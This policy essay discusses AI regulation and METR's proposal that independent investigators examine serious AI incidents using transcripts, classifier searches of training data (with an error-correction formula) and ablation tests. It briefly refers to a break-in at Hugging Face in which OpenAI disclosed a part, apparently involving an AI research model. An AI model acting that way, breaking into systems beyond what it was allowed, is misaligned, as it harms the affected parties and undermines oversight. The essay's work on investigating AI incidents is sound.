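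The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for lawmakers, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring audits, because a law can let the auditor choose the tests. Without an audit, the public has to trust that the company's disclosures are true.

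### Access for incident investigators

None of the three state laws guarantees outside researchers the access they need to explain an incident. According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, that companies keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

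The investigators should be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff and run every model involved, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also be able to search the training data with a classifier, here a language model told to flag a certain kind of behaviour. The search could show how often the model under investigation had done something similar in training, and whether training had rewarded it.

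A classifier makes mistakes, but investigators can correct for them. If it catches a share t of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and it flags a share r of all training episodes, the true share of cases is:

p = (r − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of real cases, wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and flags 3% of all episodes. The true share is then 0.02/0.89, or about 2.2%. The company could run the classifier itself and hand over only the totals, which would protect its data, but the investigators would still need to read a sample of episodes to measure the two error rates. These rates matter a great deal for rare behaviour, because if the classifier flagged 1.1% of episodes, nearly all of the flags could be mistakes.

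For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain the model without some of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is better evidence of cause than a count, but repeating a large training run is expensive, and removing data can change other behaviour too. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

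In August, the Hugging Face investigators could neither run the research model nor search its training data. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* compared this unfavourably with the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and argued that the law should compel companies to cooperate after a sufficiently severe incident. Such a law would need to cover more incidents than California's current definition does. Air crash investigators also study accidents in which nobody died, and AI incidents without deaths may offer the most useful warning.
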